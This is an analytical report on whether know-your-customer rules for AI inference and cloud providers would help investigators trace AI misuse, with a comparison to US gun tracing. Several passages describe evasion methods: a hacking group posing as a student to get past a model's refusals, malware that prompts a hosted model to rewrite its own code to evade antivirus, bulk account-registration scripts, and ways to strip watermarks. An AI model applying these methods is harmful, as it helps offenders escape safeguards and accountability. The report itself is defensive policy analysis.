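# Would know-your-customer rules for inference providers help trace AI misuse?

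## What the rules would require, and of whom

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a business to identify its customers, before or while serving them, and to keep the record. Banks developed the practice. Since 2021, US officials, researchers and AI companies have proposed or adopted versions of it for businesses that rent out computers over the internet or sell access to AI models. Some want to keep rival states away from advanced chips, some want to shut out hackers, and some expect the records to help investigators find people who have used AI to do harm. Whether the records would help investigators depends mainly on which company has to ask for a name, what it has to write down, and how many other companies stand between it and the user.

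Inference means running a trained AI model to produce an answer. An inference provider runs a model, on its own or rented machines, to answer customers' requests, whether or not it built the model. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, provide inference for their own models. Other companies serve open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run without an account with the maker. A compute provider, such as Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud business, rents out the machines on which customers train or run models. A reseller buys access to models or machines and sells it on, so the provider sees the reseller and not the end user.

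Logging means keeping a record of which account sent which request, when, and sometimes what it said. It is separate from KYC, and an investigator usually needs both, because logs link a request to an account and KYC records link the account to a named customer. A trace follows records from an object or event back to a named person. Police use the word mostly for guns, where a trace runs from the serial number to the first retail buyer, who may not be the person who fired the gun. One reason they can differ is the straw purchase, in which someone passes the check on behalf of a person who would fail it or wants to stay unnamed. The same arrangement is possible with an AI account.

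### One request and the companies that handle it

Suppose a man uses a small writing app to help him write a fraudulent email. He signs up with an email address and a bank card. The company behind the app doesn't run its own model, so when he presses "send", the app's server passes his text to an inference provider along with an API key, a long string of characters that identifies the app's paying account. (An API, or application programming interface, is the channel through which one program calls another.) The provider checks the key, runs the model, charges the app's account and returns the answer. The provider may itself rent its machines from a compute provider.

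Each company in this chain has different information. The app's owner has the man's email address, card details, IP address and probably his text. The inference provider has the text, the time and the key, but the key belongs to the app. Unless the app sends an identifier for each user, all its users appear to the provider as one customer. The compute provider knows the inference provider as a client and how many hours of chip time to bill, but it would not normally read what its clients run.

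The chain can be shorter. If the man opens an account directly with the inference provider, one company holds both his request and his account details, which is the best case for an investigator. If he rents a machine and runs an open-weight model on it, there is no inference provider. The compute provider has a customer record, but only the man has a log of what he asked. If he runs the model on a computer at home, no company has a customer record or a log.

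Providers often collect little information about their customers. In 2021, the US Commerce Department asked cloud companies and others what they collect before opening an account. Commenters answered that there was no uniform set of data, but that providers normally require an email address and a payment method. Anyone can open an email account under any name. The payment method is more useful because a bank has usually checked the cardholder's identity, and for many accounts it is probably the closest thing to an identity record. But it leads to the user only if they paid with their own card. API keys further weaken the link between account and user, because anyone who has a key can use it, and people resell and steal both keys and accounts.

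### Refusing, noticing and naming

Advocates of identity checks often conflate three purposes. First, a provider that knows its customers can refuse some of them, such as a company under sanctions. Second, it can detect that twenty accounts belong to one person, or that a customer who closed an account last week has opened another. Third, after someone has been harmed, an investigator can ask the provider for the name of the person behind the request.

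A record can be good enough for one of these purposes and useless for another. To refuse a customer, the provider needs a correct answer at sign-up to a question such as whether the company is Chinese-owned, but it needs no log. To notice a suspicious cluster of accounts, it hardly needs legal names, since shared cards, shared addresses and similar behaviour are often enough. Anthropic (2026) reported in its September threat intelligence report that over six months its team had identified and disrupted a series of cyber operations by suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals out for money and politically motivated individuals. Its internal name for people it observes abusing AI is "Generative Threat Groups", and it could evidently cut off groups that it knew only by a label.

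Identifying the person behind a harm afterward is more demanding than refusing service or noticing misuse. The record has to contain the true identity of whoever sent the request, and the provider has to keep it until someone asks for it. This report is about whether KYC rules would make that identification possible. Advocates of KYC for AI can fairly count success at refusing or noticing as a separate benefit, but it isn't evidence that the records would identify anyone.

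### What governments and researchers have proposed

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) made the best-developed early case for such rules. It was concerned with the building of powerful models. US export controls at the time stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips but not from renting them through the cloud, and US cloud companies had no duty to verify who was renting. Egan and Heim wanted the government to set a threshold in total computing operations, which providers can work out from the chip-hours they already count for billing. For customers above the threshold, providers would gather identifying information, look for fraud, keep records and report to the government anyone who matched an official high-risk profile. Egan and Heim saw a clear advantage over controls on chip sales, because a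 provider can cut off a cloud customer at any moment but cannot recall an exported chip.

The paper leaves out inference, with a footnote that puts large-scale deployment of models beyond its scope and mentions oversight of it as a possible later tool. This was a reasonable choice for a paper about who is building frontier models, but it excludes most of what tracing misuse would require, because misusing a finished model takes very little computing. Someone who has a chatbot write phishing messages, or who rents a single machine to run an open-weight model, would come nowhere near a threshold meant for frontier training.

 

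The Commerce Department came closer to addressing the question on January 29, 2024, with a proposal that grew out of an older concern about hacking. An executive order of January 2021 had told the department to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers, and an October 2023 order on AI had added foreign resellers and the training of large models. The proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), describes foreign hackers who rent US servers, use them for theft or espionage, and quickly move to replacements. Some rent through foreign resellers who "might not track identity", which makes it harder for law enforcement to get identifying information through legal demands. This argument about tracing also applies to AI resellers.

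The department also wrote tracing into the purpose clause of the draft, which reads in part "to facilitate law enforcement requests for such records". The text is in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in an online collection of AI laws and policy documents. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, a cloud company would have to obtain:

- the customer's full legal name and address, and the places from which they would use the service
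- the means and source of payment, down to the card number or cryptocurrency wallet
- an email address and a telephone number
- the IP addresses from which the customer reached or administered the account, with dates and times
- for a business, the names of its beneficial owners, meaning anyone who controls it or holds at least 25 percent of it.

The company would check documents or use other means until it had a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. It would keep the file for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. US providers would also have to make sure their foreign resellers ran the same kind of programme.

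Many commenters on the department's earlier notice supported keeping records across a broad range of products, but some predicted that any such rule would be ineffective because malicious actors are savvy enough to avoid identity verification. The department kept the requirement, let providers fit their procedures to their size and risk, and accepted that at least some of them would face compliance costs.

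The draft leaves large gaps for tracing AI misuse. It covers only foreign customers, so the rule stops applying to an account once the provider determines that the customer and all the beneficial owners are "US persons", a term that includes anyone located in the United States. It is also limited to infrastructure, which it defines as computing on which customers can run software of their own choosing. Someone who sends text to a model that the provider has chosen and runs does not obviously fit that definition. On a plain reading, an inference provider that rents its machines would appear in the cloud company's records as a customer, but the people who use its models would not. The records include when a customer connected but not what the customer asked a model to do. The part of the draft that deals directly with AI requires reports on foreign customers who train large models, which is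 a different activity from using them.

The draft never became a binding rule, and AGORA lists it as proposed but not enacted. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 order that was the basis for the duty concerning foreign resellers.

A rule on renting chips from abroad did take effect, on November 19, 2026. It is an interim final rule, which binds at once, though the agency takes comments until January 19, 2027. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to certain companies. These are companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China. "Significant"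 means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, the export rules' measure of chip speed, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The count covers all data centres that share work over a network, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a customer between buildings. Operators that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

To comply, a data centre operator has to find out who owns its customers, so the rule brings in a kind of KYC. But the operator learns about corporate ownership, not individual users. The licence test does not depend on which individual logs in, and a customer who rents a few dozen chips falls far below the threshold wherever its parent company is based. The government also did not present the rule as a way of catching offenders. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence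 Technology* (2026) gives the aim as stopping companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing chip restrictions.

### What the companies ask for themselves

None of these measures clearly requires inference providers to ask users for identification. Some of the largest providers have started doing so voluntarily for particular products. In April 2025 OpenAI introduced a check called Verified Organization, which gave developers access to its more advanced models. *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (Biometric Update, 2025) reported that a person had to submit a government ID from a supported country, and that each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. The check followed an announcement that OpenAI would remove accounts of users from China and North Korea.

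OpenAI has since tightened the limit. According to its help page *API Organization Verification*, an individual can verify only one account or organisation, and someone who tries more than once may lose access. The limit makes straw purchases more expensive, since a seller of verified accounts needs a new person for each one, but it doesn't show that the person whose ID was checked is the one who later uses the account. OpenAI may ask for a business check, an identity check or both, depending on the product. An applicant who fails keeps the access they already had, so the check controls access only to particular features.

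Anthropic began identity checks for some Claude users in April 2026 (Dawan Africa, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the company uses them for "a few use cases" and may also prompt users as part of routine integrity checks. The user holds up a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card and may have to take a live selfie. Persona, an outside verification company, collects and holds the images, and Anthropic can view them through Persona's platform when it needs to, for instance to review an appeal. Anthropic promises not to share the data with anyone else except where the law requires it in response to valid legal process. Investigators could use that process to trace a verified account to a face and a document number, which reveal much more than an email address.

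The difficulty is covering people who use a model through another company's app. Techzine, a technology news site, noted in June 2026 that Anthropic's revised policy on identity checks did not apply to business customers, including those who use the API to build apps and sell them to others. Anthropic does verify some businesses separately, but those checks identify only the registered company and the person who filled in the form, not the app's users.

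### The order of June 2026

A US government order shows what happens when a provider needs identity data that it does not have. On June 12, 2026, the government directed Anthropic to suspend access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the order covered its own foreign employees and that it would have to disable both models for all customers "to ensure compliance". Anthropic understood the government to be concerned about a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards, but disputed that the method was serious. The government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive*. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims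 New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described the order as an unprecedented use of export control law, aimed at the mere use of a model.

Anthropic cut off all users because it had no immediate way to verify who they were, according to Techzine. The order was based on nationality, and an ordinary account record contains hardly any evidence of that. A payment card shows which bank issued it and an IP address gives a rough location, so a Canadian in Chicago looks much like an American in Chicago. Even the identity check that Anthropic had started in April would not have been enough, since it accepts driving licences, and an American licence does not generally prove citizenship. For a corporate customer, Anthropic would have needed the nationality of every employee with a login.

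The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, eighteen days after imposing them, and access began to return on July 1. By then Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, The Next Web reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised companies to consider whether they need internal controls to establish AI users' nationality. Gizmodo reported speculation that Anthropic might use its new checks to admit only people who could prove US citizenship.

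The episode is good evidence that a provider without identity data can apply a rule about one class of people at short notice only by applying it to everybody, but it is weak evidence about tracing. If the police had asked Anthropic that same Friday who had sent a particular request, the company would have needed the records of only one account, and a payment card might have been enough to identify the sender.

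### Verified access for security work

Providers now apply their fullest identity checks to cybersecurity, where the same request may come from a defender or an attacker. They block much of this work by default and loosen the blocks for people they have vetted. Anthropic's scheme has had three levels of access since October 6, 2026, up from one, according to its *Cyber Verification Program*. Defense Access covers work such as malware analysis and is open to organisations and to individuals who pass the ID check. Red Team Access covers authorised attacks on a client's or an employer's systems, and Specialized Access covers testing things like power grids. Both are open only to organisations, with up to 75 approved users for Red Team Access and 25 for Specialized Access. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government.

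The programme addresses several weak points in the request chain. Customers who reach Claude through Amazon, Google, Microsoft or another company's app have to link that account to a verified Anthropic profile, so the identity check still applies when they go through an intermediary. Anthropic is also phasing out long-lived API keys, which anyone can copy. Defense Access customers may use only keys that expire within seven days, and from December 15, 2026 they may not use static keys at all. Resale needs separate approval, and Anthropic has closed the usual reseller gap for this group mainly by not yet approving products that let a security firm's customers prompt the model themselves. The firm may still use Claude on a client's behalf if its own staff operate the model and hand over finished work.

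Logging is less complete. Anthropic requires data retention for members of the programme to watch for misuse, but organisations that already hold an exemption for its most capable models can take part with no retention, so some of the best-identified customers leave the fewest records of their requests. In October, Anthropic restricted the programme on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running other companies' models, because the platform did not yet support human review of automated safety flags.

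OpenAI runs a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, under the name Daybreak. Individuals go through a government ID check and KYC, as Biometric Update reported in *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They must also sign in with a physical security key, a small device whose secret nobody can copy or back up elsewhere, according to OpenAI. This makes it harder to sell a verified login to a stranger, although the owner could still post them the device. For enterprise customers, OpenAI may check the organisation instead of each person. Botcrawl, a security news site, reported that OpenAI may limit access through third-party platforms, where it has a less direct view of the user and the purpose of the request.

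Both programmes cover only people who ask for looser safeguards. Someone who gets an ordinary model to write a phishing email has no need to apply, and may have given the provider only an email address and a payment card. Whether a log still exists by the time anyone asks for it will depend on the product. Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention period for Fable 5 at launch, saying this was to study and counter attacks on the model's safeguards.

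## What must go right for a record to lead to an offender

A missing log is only one of the ways in which an investigation can fail. Before a provider's records can lead from a harm to the person responsible for it, seven things have to go right:

1. Someone notices the harm.
2. Someone recognises that the offender used AI.
3. Investigators work out which provider ran the model.
4. The provider still has its log and can match the harm to an account.
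5. The name on the account belongs to a real person.
6. That person is the offender, and not somebody whose account or identity the offender borrowed, bought or stole.
7. The offender is somewhere that the police and courts can reach.

Know-your-customer rules can help establish only whether the name on an account is real and whether its owner is the offender. A passport check makes a made-up name less likely, and a live selfie makes it more likely that the passport's owner opened the account. Neither check helps a detective recognize that a chatbot wrote a fraudulent email, recover a deleted log or get a suspect extradited. Only a logging rule would help preserve the log, and the US Commerce Department's 2024 draft rule didn't require companies to record what customers asked a model.

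### A worked example with invented numbers

The numbers below are invented to show how the steps combine. Suppose victims report 1,000 incidents in which the offender used AI. Investigators recognise the AI use in 50 percent of them, which leaves 500. The KYC rule covers the provider in 50 percent of those, which leaves 250. The provider can match a log to an account in 60 percent of those, which leaves 150 before KYC has made any difference.

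Suppose the account record gives the offender's real name in 20 percent of the 150 cases without KYC, since some people pay with their own card, and in 50 percent with it. That makes 30 named offenders without the rule and 75 with it. If the police can reach 40 percent of the people they can name, they find 12 offenders without KYC and 30 with it. Finding an offender here means having the right name and being able to reach the person, whether or not a conviction follows.

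So the rule multiplies the number of offenders found by two and a half, but 970 of the 1,000 incidents still end with nobody found. Changing one assumption at a time gives an idea of which steps matter most.

| Change to the invented example | Found without KYC | Found with KYC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 30 |
| Investigators recognise AI use every time | 24 | 60 |
| Providers match a log every time | 20 | 50 |
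| Providers match a log in 30 percent of cases | 6 | 15 |
| Police can reach every offender they can name | 30 | 75 |
| Every KYC record gives the offender's name | – | 60 |
| Half the offenders at covered providers move elsewhere | – | 15 |

Because the chances of success at each step multiply, KYC helps more when the other steps work well. It helps find 18 more offenders in the basic example, 36 more if investigators always recognise AI use, and 9 more if providers can match a log in only 30 percent of cases. A perfect identity check would find fewer people (60) than an ordinary one combined with police who could reach every suspect (75), though rules for AI companies can do little about extradition.

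The last row of the table is the most worrying for advocates of KYC. If half the offenders at covered providers move somewhere the rule doesn't apply, the number found falls from 30 to 15, barely more than the 12 found with no rule. If 60 percent move, the number falls to 12, the same as with no rule.

That calculation favors the rule because it assumes that the people who leave are like those who stay. Careless offenders, who would have used their own names anyway, have little reason to move, and neither do those who can pass the check with someone else's passport. The people with most reason to leave are the 45 whom the check would newly expose. If those 45 leave, the police are back to finding 12, although only 30 percent of the offenders have moved. The example errs in the other direction by counting nobody found through an uncovered provider, since some of those providers would have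 a usable payment record and answer a police request.

### How an account differs from a gun

Gun tracing is the obvious comparison, but its strengths and weaknesses are the opposite of those of tracing AI misuse. When police recover a gun, they know that somebody used a gun and can start from its serial number, so the early steps take little work. AI text usually has nothing like a serial number, so once someone has pasted a model's answer into an email, it looks like any other text.

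Investigators can sometimes recognise AI use from style. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes criminals who planned a mass attack using a flaw that the software's maker didn't know about. Their script could get past two-factor authentication in a widely used administration tool. Google had high confidence that an AI model had helped, because the script was full of explanatory notes, had a textbook layout and included a severity score that the model had apparently made up. Google did not believe its own Gemini had been involved, but it didn't identify the provider. In another case, code that Google links to Russian intrusions in Ukraine checked the computer's daylight saving status 32 times, apparently to make the program look harmless. An attacker could remove such clues with a few minutes of editing, and a two-line text message contains hardly any.

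Account records could be much more useful for tracing AI misuse than sales records are for tracing guns. A gun dealer normally learns nothing more about a gun after selling it, and the record of the sale may be years old when someone fires the gun. An AI provider keeps learning about a customer with every login and payment, and its log may record the offence itself, such as a user's request for a fraudulent email and the minute they made it.

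A provider can sometimes start from the log, before any victim has complained. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes how MuddyWater, an Iranian state-backed group that had been posing as a student to get round Gemini's refusals, asked the model for help with a script containing the web address of the group's control server and its encryption key. Google used these to disrupt the wider campaign. Nobody had to notice a harm, recognise AI use or guess the provider, which are the three hardest steps in AI tracing. However, the script led to a server and a known group, not publicly to a named person, and people who work for the Iranian state are mostly out of reach of Western police.

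KYC should also do more against a persistent offender than against someone who misuses AI once, provided he doesn't keep changing accounts, because each offence is another chance to find a matching log. Suppose, with the same invented numbers, that one man commits ten offences through one covered provider. Each has a 30 percent chance of leading to a matched log (50 percent for recognising AI use times 60 percent for the log). If the chances are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten leads to a match is 1 − 0.7<sup>10</sup>, or about 97 percent. Whether he gets caught then depends almost entirely on whether the account has his real name and whether the police can reach him.

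### API keys inside malicious software

An API key inside malware is the nearest thing to a serial number. Most malware doesn't need a key, because its author can have a model write the code in advance and ship the finished program. In 2025, however, researchers began to find programs that call a hosted model while they run, which requires a key.

The best-known example is LameHug. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, found this malware in a phishing campaign against government bodies, inside a ZIP file posing as a ministry document. Security Affairs' *LameHug* reported that CERT-UA linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government. LameHug sent prompts to Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-weight models and runs them for customers. The prompts asked a model called Qwen2.5-Coder for Windows commands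 that would list the computer's hardware and networks and copy the user's documents to a folder. LameHug then ran whatever commands the model returned.

Anyone who analyzed LameHug's code could see which provider it called and which keys it used, but the keys didn't lead to APT28. The security firm Cato Networks found about 270 Hugging Face keys (The Hacker News, 2025), and Google thinks the attackers had probably stolen the ones they used. Tracing a stolen key leads to the victim of the theft. An identity check at Hugging Face would have made the victim's name more reliable, which may help investigators work out how the thief got the key, but it wouldn't have identified the thief.

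PROMPTFLUX, which Google found in June 2025, looks more promising for tracing. It carried a key for Google's own Gemini, and one version prompted Gemini every hour to rewrite its entire source code to hide it from antivirus software. The prompt included an instruction to keep the key in each new version, so the key would remain as an identifying mark while the rest of the code changed. Google had issued the key and could disable the account behind it. Even so, Google Threat Intelligence Group did not attribute PROMPTFLUX to a specific group, and noted only that the file names looked like the work of criminals out for money. The program was still experimental and couldn't yet break into a network, so the police may have had no victim to start from.

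Attackers have also found ways to make a key less useful as evidence. PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program that uses Gemini to navigate the phone's screen, starts with a built-in key, but Google Threat Intelligence Group found that the program's operators can send it a new one remotely, so a key from a captured copy may no longer be in use. Other programs carry no key. QUIETVAULT, which steals login credentials from programmers, uses AI tools already installed on the infected computer. Wiz's *The emerging use of malware invoking AI* describes an August 2025 attack through a popular programming package that tried the same thing with Claude, Gemini and Amazon's Q. Any log of those requests would be under the victim's account.

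Many harmless files also contain keys. Alex Delamotte and Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro of the security firm SentinelOne searched a year of uploads to VirusTotal, a service where people submit suspicious files for scanning. Their report, *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild*, explains that keys from different providers have recognisable formats, so a search can find them and show which company issued them. The search found over 7,000 files containing more than 6,000 different keys. Most were harmless programs whose developers had left a key in by mistake, according to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*, though the search did lead to previously unknown malware. Thieves can also take the keys that developers leave in their programs.

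Wiz notes that calls to a hosted model probably leave an audit log that the AI company can investigate, and that the attackers could have gotten the same benefit by generating the code beforehand. An academic prototype called PromptLock avoided the log by running a model locally. So if police started catching people through API keys, malware authors could stop including the keys and lose little.

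### What a watermark could add

A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. In a simple version, the provider uses a secret key to split the vocabulary in two before each word, and makes the model slightly more likely to choose from the favoured half. Someone with the key can then count the favoured words and see whether there are more than chance would produce.

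The count needs a reasonable amount of text. Suppose that half the words in ordinary writing fall in the favoured half by chance, and that watermarking raises this to 70 percent. A watermarked 200-word email would then have about 140 favoured words, and an unmarked one would reach 140 less than once in a hundred million times. A watermarked 20-word text message would have about 14, and an unmarked one would reach 14 about one time in seventeen. A watermark of this strength could be good evidence about a long phishing email and almost none about a short text.

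When it works, a watermark helps investigators recognise AI use and identify the provider, the two steps where AI compares worst with guns. It normally doesn't identify the account. A provider could give each account its own pattern, so that the text could be traced to a customer even after the provider had deleted the log. But the provider would have to compare the text with every customer's pattern. With a billion accounts, a test that wrongly matches less than once in a hundred million comparisons would still match about seven innocent accounts. A longer text or a stronger watermark would fix that, though a stronger watermark may make the writing worse.

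An offender can weaken a watermark by rewording or translating the text, possibly with a second model that has no watermark. Computer code is also harder to mark than prose because fewer ways of writing it work. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine can leave the watermark out. A watermark would mainly catch people who paste a covered provider's answer unchanged, and there are probably quite a lot of them.

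### Why there may be no log

If there is no key and no watermark, a provider has to match the harm to an account by searching its stored text, which may have been deleted. For API customers, OpenAI keeps the logs it uses to detect abuse, which may include prompts and answers, for up to 30 days by default. It can keep them longer if the law requires it or if it reasonably needs to do so to protect someone from harm. A quick request from the police may save a log, but a company may only discover that it paid a fake invoice when the real supplier complains two months later, and by then the log may have been deleted.

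Some business customers get zero data retention, under which the provider doesn't store prompts and answers after processing the request. OpenAI treats account details, usage statistics and billing information separately from this content, so a record of who the customer was can survive. That record might be enough when police have found an API key in malware, because the key identifies the account without any text. It is far less useful when they have only an email. Providers can still keep narrow categories of content. OpenAI, for example, keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, even for customers with zero retention, because the law requires it to report apparent cases.

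The largest providers now compete over data retention. Anthropic expected its 30-day retention rule of June 2026 to be unpopular, but considered it "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI agreed about the danger, and its head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave the example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a different remedy. Automated systems look for patterns across a customer's requests, while the text stays on the customer's own machines or is encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI receives the type and severity of any alert but none of the text.

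Anthropic has since moved the same way. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* reported that customers objected to the June policy and that Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that stores the monitoring data in cloud storage the customer controls. Anthropic is introducing it in stages from autumn 2026 and, in the meantime, letting eligible customers use its Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications. Alerts will go straight to the customer without Anthropic's staff needing to look at anything, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026).

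These systems may be good at detecting misuse, but they leave the police to ask the customer for the text instead of the provider. If a bank employee uses the bank's AI account for fraud, the bank has the text and a strong reason to hand it over. But if the customer is the offender, the suspect holds the only readable copy. OpenAI limits this risk by approving customers before they get zero retention, and consumer ChatGPT accounts aren't eligible, so a fraudster with a throwaway email address is unlikely to qualify. However, an approved app may have thousands of users whom OpenAI has never approved, and the app may not keep logs either.

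Private inference goes further, because the provider can't read the prompt even while the model is answering it. Miller (2026) explains in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that the user's device encrypts the prompt and sends it to a protected machine, where only the code inside can decrypt it. The machine's hardware signs a certificate stating which code is running. The user can check the certificate against the published source code before sending anything, instead of trusting the provider's promise not to look. Smaller providers such as Phala, NEAR AI and Venice already sell this service. OpenAI began testing its own version with a small group of customers in November 2026.

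A provider could check every customer's passport and still offer private inference, in which case it would know who its customers were without knowing what they had asked. It might be able to show that an account was active on a certain evening, but it couldn't show that the account produced a particular email.

Private inference, where only the user can read the requests, is still a small part of the market. Before November 11, Phala handled 40 to 75 billion tokens (short pieces of text) a day through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many providers. That was at most about 0.3 percent of OpenRouter's traffic. OpenRouter then dropped Phala after a breach, and Miller found that the breached server had been running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. NEAR AI was also attacked in November, through a flaw in the code inside its protected machines. But a leak to a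 hacker doesn't give the police a log. If OpenAI offers private inference widely, the share of requests that only the user can read will be much larger.

### Making replacement accounts expensive

KYC could also reduce misuse without identifying an offender, by making it harder to replace an account that the provider has closed. Replacing one is easy now. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that a Chinese-linked group tried to use a public script that automatically registers premium AI accounts, bypasses CAPTCHAs and text-message verification, and immediately cancels the accounts. Another group used tools that pool many Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts, so losing one has little effect. If each account required a different passport and a live face check, a script alone wouldn't be enough. OpenAI's limit of one verification per person already works this way.

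The offender cares about the price of an account divided by the number of requests it can make before the provider closes it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an account costs $2 and lasts for 1,000 phishing messages, which adds 0.2 cents to the cost of each message. If a check raises the price to $40 and better monitoring closes the account after 100 messages, the account adds 40 cents per message, or 200 times as much. Many bulk scams would not be worth running at that price, even if no offender were traced. The figures of 12 and 30 in the worked example don't include this benefit.

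In its 2024 proposal, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security allowed for this argument by offering to exempt cloud companies from checking customers' identities if they followed good security practices to deter abuse.

The main weakness of the argument is that offenders will buy the cheapest access. If a fresh verified account costs $40 but a stolen one costs less, the check mostly pushes them to buy stolen accounts. The security company Rescana (2026) reports that stolen AI accounts and keys sell for as little as $30, though this is one vendor's figure, not a survey of prices. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes underground markets for such credentials and victims with fraudulent bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars. An offender can also use a stolen business account heavily before anyone closes it. Business Standard (2026)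 reported that in a May 2026 case investigated by the security firm CrowdStrike, an attacker who had taken over a company's cloud login sent nearly 200,000 requests to AI models in two minutes. At $30 for that many requests, each would cost about 0.015 cents. Identity checks therefore need to come with better protection for existing accounts, such as keys that expire quickly.

The effect of a higher price also depends on the buyer. At $30 each, the 270 keys linked to LameHug would have cost $8,100, a negligible sum for an intelligence service. A fraudster who needs a new account every day and earns little from each message would be affected much more. Someone who wants one account to write one blackmail letter would pay the extra cost only once, and may well be willing to.

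## What gun sale records and traces have shown

Gun dealers in the United States have long had to keep customer records like those KYC rules would require of AI companies. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) uses these records to trace hundreds of thousands of guns a year to a buyer. It publishes detailed figures on how often traces succeed and how often the buyer is the person police found with the gun, but it has published far less on how many crimes the records help solve.

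### From a recovered gun to a buyer's name

Two duties in the Gun Control Act of 1968 make a trace possible, according to ATF's *National Tracing Center*. Manufacturers and importers must mark every gun, and licensed businesses must record each gun they take in and each one they sell. When the police recover a gun, the trace runs like this:

1. The police send the gun's description and serial number to ATF's National Tracing Center in West Virginia, the only place in the country that traces crime guns.
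2. The centre asks the manufacturer or importer which business received the gun.
3. If that business was a wholesaler, the centre asks it which dealer bought the gun.
4. The dealer looks up the serial number and finds the form that the buyer filled in at the counter, for which the dealer had to check an identity document.
5. The centre passes the buyer's name to the police.

A gun trace stops at the first retail buyer because federal law doesn't require private sellers to keep a record. If that buyer later sold the gun to a neighbour or a burglar stole it, the dealer's form still has the buyer's name on it.

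CustomsMobile's *Responses to requests for information* reprints the regulation that gives each licensed gun business 24 hours to answer ATF's tracing centre. ATF reports that a routine trace takes seven to ten days on average and that the centre aims to finish urgent ones in less than 24 hours. Some large companies let the centre search their sales records directly. According to ATF's *Fact Sheet* on the centre, staff can search these records only by serial number, and the data stays with the company. An AI rule could copy this arrangement. Investigators would submit an API key or account number and get back one customer record, and there would be no central list of who uses AI. Speed would matter more than it does for guns, though, because OpenAI normally keeps its API logs for 30 days, and a ten-day trace would use up a third of that time.

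Many of the dealers have gone out of business. Dealers must send their records to ATF within 30 days of closing, and ATF used this archive to complete 46 percent of the trace requests it received in 2022 and 2023. The archive held about 1.3 billion images in mid-2025. Because federal law forbids a registry of gun owners, ATF cannot search the images by name or use software to read the text, and NBC Chicago has described staff paging through records one at a time. Inference is a young business and some providers will fail, so a KYC rule that leaves records with providers would need a plan for what happens to them when a provider closes.

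ATF's tracing centre received 654,879 trace requests in the 2025 fiscal year, nearly 70 percent more than ten years earlier, and expected more than 680,000 in 2026, according to the agency's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Budget* (2026). ATF traced 75 percent of guns recovered inside the United States to a buyer in 2017 and 80 percent in 2023. The crime analyst Jeff Asher calculates in *How New ATF Firearms Trace Data Helps Tell A Story* (2026) that the share passed 80 percent for the first time in 2025.

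Some of the remaining traces fail because someone filed off the serial number, the police described the gun wrongly, or a record is missing. Others fail because someone made the gun at home from parts, so it never had a dealer. The gun control group Everytown (2026) puts homemade guns at 4 percent of the crime guns that police recovered and traced between 2017 and 2023.

Dealers also make mistakes. ATF's *Fact Sheet* for the 2025 fiscal year lists 8,472 compliance inspections of gun businesses, in which inspectors cited 23,415 failures to obtain a completed buyer's form and 7,134 failures to check or record an identity document. Just over half of the inspections found nothing wrong. Despite these mistakes, and despite relying on paper forms and thousands of small shops, the system reaches a name four times out of five. This is decent evidence that requiring businesses to identify customers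 can produce records that investigators can find again. AI providers should do at least as well, because their records are electronic from the start.

### What ATF counts as a lead

In an October 2026 fact sheet, ATF (2026) acknowledged that not every request to its tracing centre helps to solve a violent crime, but said that roughly 75 percent result in a lead that police can use to solve crimes. It described a lead as "a name, a location, a connection to other crimes".

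That 75 percent is almost exactly the share of traces that identify a buyer. In the 2024 fiscal year the centre carried out 614,995 traces and identified a purchaser in 464,325 of them, or 75.5 percent, according to ATF's proposed rule *Firearm Records Retention Periods* (2026). So ATF seems to count a lead whenever it finds the buyer, whether or not the police ever did anything with the name. The figure measures how well the tracing system finds records, not what police do with them.

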